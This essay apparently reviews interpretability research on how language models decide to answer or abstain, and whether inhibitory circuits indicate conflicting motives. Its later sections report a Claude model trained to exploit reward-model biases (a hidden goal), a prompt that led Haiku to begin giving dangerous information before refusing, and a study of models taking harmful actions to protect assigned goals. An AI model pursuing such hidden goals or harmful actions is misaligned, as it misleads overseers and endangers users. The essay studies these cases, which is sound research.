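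Even on questions where the model eventually abstained, the margin rose through most of the layers and fell sharply only in the last fifth. By 60% to 70% of the way through the model, more than twice as many components promoting commitment had appeared as components promoting abstention, but the totals were nearly equal by the end.

Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting ones raised it to 41.8%. At scaling factors of 100 or 1,000, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but the abstention-promoting components never eliminated answers to unanswerable ones. A component scaled that much overwhelms everything else in the residual stream, so this comparison is weak evidence about how the models ordinarily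 work.

Weak abstention also explains only half of the errors. The models declined 32.0% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable questions they answered. Uniformly stronger abstention would therefore make them answer fewer unanswerable questions but decline more answerable ones, as happened in the amplification test, where the share of answerable questions they declined rose to 41.5%. The models need a better way to tell the two kinds of question apart at the output.

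Much of the missing information seems to be available inside the circuit. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, based on the contributions of the circuit's components. This raised accuracy by 12.2 points over using the sign of the margin and reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

The names of the two groups can also mislead. A commitment-promoting component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, but it doesn't have to favour answering overall. When the researchers ablated these components, the rate of switches from abstaining to answering was 31.7%, compared with 3.4% from answering to abstaining. If these components did the same job as Haiku's known-answer features, removing them should have made the models abstain more.

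### Why the accounts seem to conflict

Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between models. Galeone and colleagues found that, when asked about obviously invented entities, Gemma 2 2B usually made up an answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B declined every time. So Haiku's default can't be universal, and size alone doesn't determine whether a model has one.

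Che and Li's swaps suggest a similar difference. Swapping in an unfamiliar value made Llama 3.1 8B decline questions about known entities, but swapping in a familiar value did little to make it answer questions about unknown ones. We would expect this if declining were the default and familiarity were necessary but not sufficient for an answer. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, as if answering were the default and unfamiliarity were necessary for declining. This interpretation is speculative, because backup signals could also explain why the familiar value had so little effect in Llama.

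The types of question also differ. Lindsey and colleagues used short questions about people, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. All three kinds can include familiar names. A question about a future event in a well-known country might activate known-entity features and switch off a default to decline, even though the answer doesn't exist. The late abstention that Nguyen and colleagues observed would then have to come from other evidence that the question is unanswerable. Researchers could test this by checking whether known-entity features are more active on the unanswerable questions that these models answer.

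In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) provide some evidence that the type of question matters. They found separate directions in Qwen3-4B for abstaining on ambiguous questions, unknown entities and harmful requests. They built each direction from pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel" followed by a real or an invented title. Adding or subtracting a direction in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained.

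The directions overlap slightly, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, compared with a typical chance value of about 0.02. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on unknown entities but hardly changed how it responded to harmful requests. Subtracting the harmful-request direction had a wider effect, and in one case led the model to invent an actress for a film character that doesn't exist. Itai and colleagues tested only this model and Llama 3.2 3B, but their results are evidence against a single mechanism for all abstention.

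Haiku's refusals of harmful requests work differently from its default refusal of questions about unfamiliar people, which evidence of familiarity switches off. In the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues describe, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which then promote a refusal.

The rest of the conflict may come from the level at which each study describes the model. "Default" refers to what happens when no exception applies, while "early" and "late" refer to the order of the layers, so a default can act late. For example, if early layers always added 4 to the margin, and late "can't answer" components subtracted 6 unless known-answer features had switched them off, the margin would end at −2 for an unknown person and +4 for a famous one. For the unknown person, the margin would favor answering after the early layers and declining after the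 late ones, even though declining was the default.

The margin may also exaggerate the early support for answering. Every token outside the 17 abstention tokens counts as the start of an answer, so any computation that helps choose an ordinary opening word adds to commitment. The margin can also miss the influence of known-entity features, because they can affect the outcome by inhibiting other features rather than writing directly to these logits.

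This explanation makes the two accounts compatible but doesn't show that both are right about the same model. To show that, researchers would have to trace features and measure whole components in one model, on the same questions. For now, a combination of all three differences is the most likely explanation. Variation between models is the best supported of the three, since it appears even when researchers use the same questions.

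### A default with an exception

The circuit in Haiku makes the model decline to answer by default. Features that indicate the answer is known switch off this default through an inhibitory link.

Parts of the circuit do resemble a contest. On the Batkin question, some features promote the name of a sport and others promote an apology. The model can't begin its reply with both, so the outcome depends on which features have the larger effect on the logits. Strength also matters on the Karpathy question, where weak known-answer activity kept the model from declining until the researchers suppressed it strongly enough.

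The link from known-answer features to "can't answer" features looks less like a contest. On the Jordan question, the known-answer features mostly suppress the "can't answer" features before the model produces its output, so the basketball features have little to overcome. Lindsey and colleagues also describe inhibition in only one direction, from familiarity to the tendency to decline. Finding this link therefore doesn't show that the model has conflicting motives.

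If each side could inhibit the other, a small initial difference could grow, which would be more like a contest. The attention results in Gemma 2 2B suggest that the missing direction may exist, because strong steering with the unknown-entity feature makes it harder for the model to fetch a fact. But that is a different model, and no one has shown both kinds of inhibition in the same model at ordinary strength.

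The Commit-Abstain Circuit looks like a contest partly because of how Nguyen and colleagues measured it. They broke down the difference between two logits into contributions from individual components, and almost any such breakdown has both positive and negative terms. The same calculation on GPT-2 Small would separate components that raise the logit for "Mary" relative to "John" from those that lower it.

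## When inhibition is evidence of conflicting motives

A system has a motivational conflict when two of its goal-like states favour incompatible actions, as when a hungry animal has to choose between eating and mating. Researchers who find an inhibitory link behind a language model's refusal or deceptive answer may suspect a similar conflict. The more often such links also appear without a conflict, the less finding one supports that suspicion.

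### The argument from base rates

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a given refusal involves conflicting motives, and researchers find an inhibitory link in every refusal that involves a conflict and in 95% of those that don't. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 refusals, 100 involve a conflict and all of them have the link, but so do 855 of the other 900. Only 100 of the 955 refusals with the link involve a conflict, so finding the link raises the probability from 10% to about 10.5%.

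A more selective sign might appear in 80% of the conflicts and 20% of the other refusals. That makes 80 + 180 = 260 refusals with the sign, and finding it raises the probability of a conflict to about 31%. This sign misses a fifth of the conflicts but is still much better evidence, because the update depends on the ratio of the two rates:

odds after finding the sign = odds before · (rate in conflicts / rate in other cases)

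The odds of conflicting motives start at 1 to 9. The inhibitory link multiplies them by 1.05, and the more selective sign multiplies them by 4. Two independent selective signs would raise the probability to 64%, but two observations from the same attribution graph would rarely be independent.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* points out that some brain structures are active in many tasks, so seeing one of them active reveals little about what the brain is doing.

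Even if inhibitory links appeared in only half of the refusals without a conflict, rather than 95%, finding one would raise the probability of a conflict only to 18%. The probability would reach 50% only if the links appeared in no more than about 11% of those refusals. Published counts of suppression in ordinary computation depend too much on how suppression is defined to establish the true figure, but they give little reason to expect one that low.

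The 100% figure may be too high, because two pathways can compete without any inhibitory link between them. On the Michael Batkin question, for example, the softmax ensures that raising the logit for a sport's name lowers the probability of the apology, even if both pathways only ever add to logits. If inhibitory links appeared in 90% of conflicts and 95% of other cases, finding one would lower the probability of a conflict from 10% to 9.5%.

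Much of the evidence about ordinary inhibition comes from small models and one-line tasks. Nobody trained GPT-2 Small to refuse harmful requests, so we can't infer from its negative heads how often inhibition appears when a modern assistant answers a harmless question. The details of the drink task also didn't carry over to Llama-2. Suppression does appear in newer models, including Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which supports a high base rate. But to learn whether refusals involve unusually many inhibitory links, or unusually strong ones, we would need to compare refusals with answers to harmless questions from the same current model, using the same method and the same cut-off for counting a link.

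### What a more telling sign would look like

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the simplest form of the most widely held theory says that an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to act so as to bring that outcome about. Critics reply that a woman who stutters would then count as wanting to stutter. The usual revision is to require a disposition to take *whatever* actions the organism believes are likely to bring about the outcome. Someone who wants a mango might look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, whereas someone who stutters doesn't look for other ways to stutter.

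Even the repaired theory has counterexamples. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault. This belief makes the player so nervous that they serve that way. The player is disposed to double-fault but doesn't want to. Some philosophers therefore define desires by their function of producing action, rather than by whatever they happen to cause.

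The content of a state matters as well as its effects. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough to understand an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start one.

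Research on animals shows how to test for two motives at once. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (2019), Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues put a receptive female into the home cages of male mice for 20 minutes. They tested the same males when well fed, after 18 or 48 hours without food, and while light stimulated neurons that produce hunger. When food was available, hungrier males spent less time mating. The female's presence also made the males eat less at every level of hunger, and they ate more than usual after she left.

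When the researchers took the food away, hungry males mated about as much as well-fed ones. The hunger remained, but the males could no longer act on it. If hunger itself stopped males from mating, removing the food would have made no difference. The experiment therefore shows two motives that can each produce behaviour alone, and that conflict when the animal can pursue only one at a time.

Together, these accounts suggest four tests for conflicting motives in a model:

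- Each side represents an outcome to bring about or avoid, beyond a particular word or a fact about the prompt.
- Each side favours the same outcome across many contexts.
- When the usual way of reaching that outcome is blocked, the system finds another.
- Each side would produce its own action if the other were absent.

Even a very simple system can pass some of these tests while failing others. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a loose sense, such as a room temperature of 70 degrees. It works toward the same outcome in summer and winter, but it can't open a window when the heater breaks.

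Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to the behaviour of language models. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines motivation as the process that starts, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour. It compares what models report about their motivation with which of two tasks they choose, how much effort they make and how well they perform. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests conflict directly by pairing an assigned goal with a harmful action, so that the model must either take the action to preserve the goal or refuse and lose the goal. It presents the same pair in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated email inbox. This separates the conflict from its presentation, as the test of consistency across contexts requires. If a model protects its goal in the inbox but not in the short prompt,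 it may be responding more to the story than to the goal.

### Applying the tests to ordinary inhibition

Copy suppression does poorly on these tests. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small works on many kinds of text, but it doesn't consistently suppress any particular word. It lowers the logit of "love" in one sentence and "Mary" in another. Saying that it aims to reduce repetition adds nothing to the description of the mechanism. The head also does little when no earlier component has predicted a copied word.

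Self-repair is a harder case because the backup name movers seem to provide another way to produce the answer when the usual one is blocked. A goal-like process would respond to the missing answer, whatever the cause. But most of the backups hardly respond to the prediction of "Mary". Repair also exceeded the loss in the smaller Pythia models. That would be odd if repair were regulating the answer, although an imperfect regulator could overshoot too. The evidence fits fixed dependencies better than a search for another way to reach the answer.

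The "can't answer" circuit in Haiku comes closest to a conflict of motives, because training rewarded both answering questions and admitting ignorance. Both responses also appear across many subjects, and interventions on the known-answer features can produce either.

However, the "can't answer" features on one side of the inhibitory link promote a way of responding, while the known-answer features on the other seem to represent familiarity with a subject. That familiarity is closer to a belief ("this is something I know") than to a goal ("I should answer"). In Chalmers's terms, the attitude is missing. A belief that switches off a response it makes unnecessary is not a rival motive, just as noticing that a door is already locked doesn't conflict with wanting to lock it.

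Rewarding a model in training for both answering and declining is also not enough to make it desire either, according to one theory of desire in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*. The theory, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends, holds that to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. During a language model's training, a separate program or model usually computes the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights, so the features the model learns need not play any part in assigning the reward.

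Nobody has tested whether Haiku would decline in other ways if its usual apologies were blocked. Researchers could block them and check whether it still avoids guessing, perhaps by asking who the person is or by marking its answer as a guess. They could also block the usual forms of an answer to a question about Michael Jordan and check whether Haiku still answers. If it found new ways to do both, and kept doing so in unfamiliar formats, that would be much stronger evidence of two goal-like states than an inhibitory link is.

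### Animal motives also work through inhibition

Inhibition does not rule out motives. Hunger in mice depends on AgRP neurons, the cells in the hypothalamus that Burnett and colleagues stimulated, which become active when an animal lacks food. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes earlier experiments in which stimulating these neurons caused intense eating and searching for food, while silencing them stopped animals from eating. Yet the neurons release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, as *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains. A cell can therefore drive an animal towards food while directly inhibiting the cells it connects to.

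AgRP neurons also reduce the influence of competing incentives. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* argues that hunger has to override other motivational systems when an animal is short of energy, and studies how inhibitory signals from these neurons help hunger do this.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, may settle such contests more generally. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes them as a selection device for cases in which several systems, such as those for energy balance and defence, need the same muscles at once. At rest, their output inhibits all the competing actions. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* describes selection as removing inhibition from the winner and increasing it on the losers. In its model, the strength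 with which action *i* can proceed is

eᵢ = 1 − yᵢ / c, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where yᵢ is the inhibitory output to that action and *c* is the output when no action is competing. For example, if *c* is 0.20 and the output to eating falls to 0.05, then *e* for eating is 0.75 and the animal can eat. If the output to fleeing rises to 0.25, *e* for fleeing is 0 and the animal stays where it is.

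The basal ganglia release the winning action through two inhibitory steps. Neurons in the striatum, the input region, inhibit the output neurons, which then stop inhibiting the thalamus. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* calls this disinhibition and describes it as a key element of action selection in models of the basal ganglia. The default circuit in Haiku is loosely similar, since known-answer features allow an answer by suppressing features that promote an apology.

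The comparison shows that an ordinary mechanism can implement a motive, but not that a similar mechanism in a model does. The evidence that hunger is a motive comes from what AgRP neurons respond to and the range of behaviour they produce. Knowing only that these neurons release GABA would not be enough to show this, because inhibitory neurons are common throughout the brain, including in areas that process vision.

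Some theories of mind make the internal mechanism matter even less, because they require no particular internal structure for a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers theories on which having a desire means being disposed to act in certain ways, or behaving in ways that an observer can best explain by a desire. The paper applies them to language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they wanted and included their suggestions in its plans. That behaviour would be hard to explain without the goal, regardless of which links inside the language model are positive and which are negative.

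This reply is persuasive against anyone who argues that a process can't be a motive because it is "only" subtraction, but it also weakens the inference from inhibition to motives. If motives depend on dispositions, an inhibitory link is evidence of a motive only insofar as it helps predict what the system will do in other circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also note that the theory is commonly restricted, so that we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system only when they explain it better than a description of its physical workings or design does. Copy suppression fails this test, but a language agent organising a party may well pass it.

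Other philosophers think that beliefs and desires depend on what a system represents internally. On their view, interpretability research bears directly on whether a model has motives, but what the model represents matters more than whether the links between its representations are positive or negative.

### A goal that researchers found by its content

Lindsey and colleagues had good independent reason to expect a hidden goal in the model they studied. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude to exploit biases in reward models, which score responses during training. Its training texts described many such biases, and although they trained it directly on only some of them, it began to act on the others too. For example, it often followed a poem with a rhyme about having written it, which it had never been rewarded for doing.

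One feature represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After listing some law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

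This evidence does well on the first two tests, and the variety of behaviours also suggests flexible means. None of it depends on finding an inhibitory link, and the attribution graphs show the bias features promoting the odd responses. They establish a goal-like state on only one side, so they don't show a conflict of motives.

Even here, behaviour that fits the goal didn't always come from it. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which fits a bias towards chocolate in recipes. The bias features contributed to that answer, but features for ordinary recipes contributed more. Direct training on this bias seems to have produced a habit that operates alongside the goal, much as a person can stutter without wanting to.

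### Complying and refusing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known case of apparent conflict in Haiku also comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They studied a prompt that led the model to begin giving dangerous information it would normally withhold, before it broke off and refused. Partway through, they write, "there are two competing tendencies", one to refuse and the other to finish the explanation. At that point the model was more likely to continue, with about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes part of the behaviour to "a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms". It also describes features that "pressure" the model to complete what it has started (quotation marks in the original).

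The tendency to refuse passes some of the tests. Using 200 varied harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, so the tendency isn't tied to a single topic. The model could also avoid giving the information by refusing outright, refusing after a word such as "However", or replacing a specific detail with a vague phrase. These could be different means to one end, or separate habits learned from different training examples.

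The complying side is much less like a goal. In the graphs, the opening words of the harmful passage come mostly from copying, grammar and the continuation of familiar patterns. These processes operate on all kinds of text and don't represent an outcome such as helping the user. The graphs don't show what causes attention patterns, so they could have missed a representation of such an outcome. Still, the published evidence fits a conflict between refusing and ordinary text completion better than a conflict between two motives.

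The same case also contains inhibition that affected only how the model refused, and so was not a sign of opposing aims. Haiku eventually began its refusal with "However", but one group of refusal features lowered the logit of that word because they promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I". Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "seems torn between two ways of refusing". When they switched off the features that favoured "However" and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly.

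In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a more puzzling kind of refusal in the same model. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but when they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for the correct answer still favoured the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model mostly seemed to have the information it failed to give.

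Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads that normally select the correct option. One pairing of features raised these heads' attention to the correct answer, while another, between features that detect harm and a feature for refusing and offering an alternative, lowered it. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. They believe that "two competing mechanisms operate simultaneously" on the heads, and they ask whether the behaviour is "genuinely strategic". They present the results as preliminary.

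This is better evidence of a motive than copy suppression, because the refusal feature has relevant content and contributes to similar behaviour elsewhere. The refusal feature interacts similarly with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, where the model tends to recommend a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. Giving a wrong answer when the format isn't suited to a refusal could be a new way to withhold information.

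Haiku's accuracy suggests a simpler explanation, which is that it was guessing. It scored 48.1% on 129 questions, well within the range we would expect from random guesses, which would average about 50%. A model that knew the right option and deliberately chose the other would score close to 0%. The negative interaction also left the two options with similar amounts of attention, which is consistent with guessing. Random answers do withhold information, so the score doesn't rule out a strategy, but inhibition that disrupts the selection of an answer could produce the same score without any plan to mislead. Before assistant training, the model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour must depend on later training, although the mechanism behind it could be older.

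### From "competing" to "drives"

These researchers can use words such as "competing" without holding that models have drives. In *Forbidden Facts* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues described requests for misinformation as a case of "competing objectives", namely helping the user and not spreading falsehoods. They found a circuit of 35 components that worked in varied ways. The two objectives came from their description of the task, and finding components that affect the outcome doesn't show that the model represents either objective as its own.

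Writing from 2025 and 2026 rarely argues directly about whether the Haiku pathways are drives, but some of it is relevant. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that terms such as deception and scheming refer to beliefs and intentions, so they describe models usefully only if those states predict what models do. It finds that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction, but accepts that a sceptic could agree with all its results and still deny that models believe anything. By the same standard, calling two pathways drives is worthwhile if it predicts behaviour that a description of the circuit would miss. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more cautiously warns that human metaphors for model internals can sometimes mislead more than they help.

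Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports tests of the model, describes a case that looks far more like inner conflict than anything in GPT-2. During training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote that a demon had possessed it and finally gave 48 as its answer. The system card calls this "answer thrashing" and defines internal conflict as tension between "mutually-incompatible beliefs, drives, or values".

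Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the correct answer. Anthropic traced the error to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. There was a real conflict, since two processes led to incompatible answers and either could determine the output. But 48 isn't a goal, and the tendency to write it was limited to one problem. A memorised answer and a correct calculation are enough to explain why the model alternated between the two answers.

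Features associated with panic and frustration were also active in some of these episodes. The panic feature is weak evidence of conflicting motives, because it was also active in many other long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress. It may represent being stuck on a difficult problem as much as any emotion.

In an interview before the model's release, one instance of Opus 4.6 said that answer thrashing could be a source of bad experience, calling it "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". Some of the interviewed instances had read drafts of the system card, so this description may partly repeat those drafts. Such a report would be evidence of a motive only if it predicted something else, such as whether the model avoids similar problems when it has a choice.
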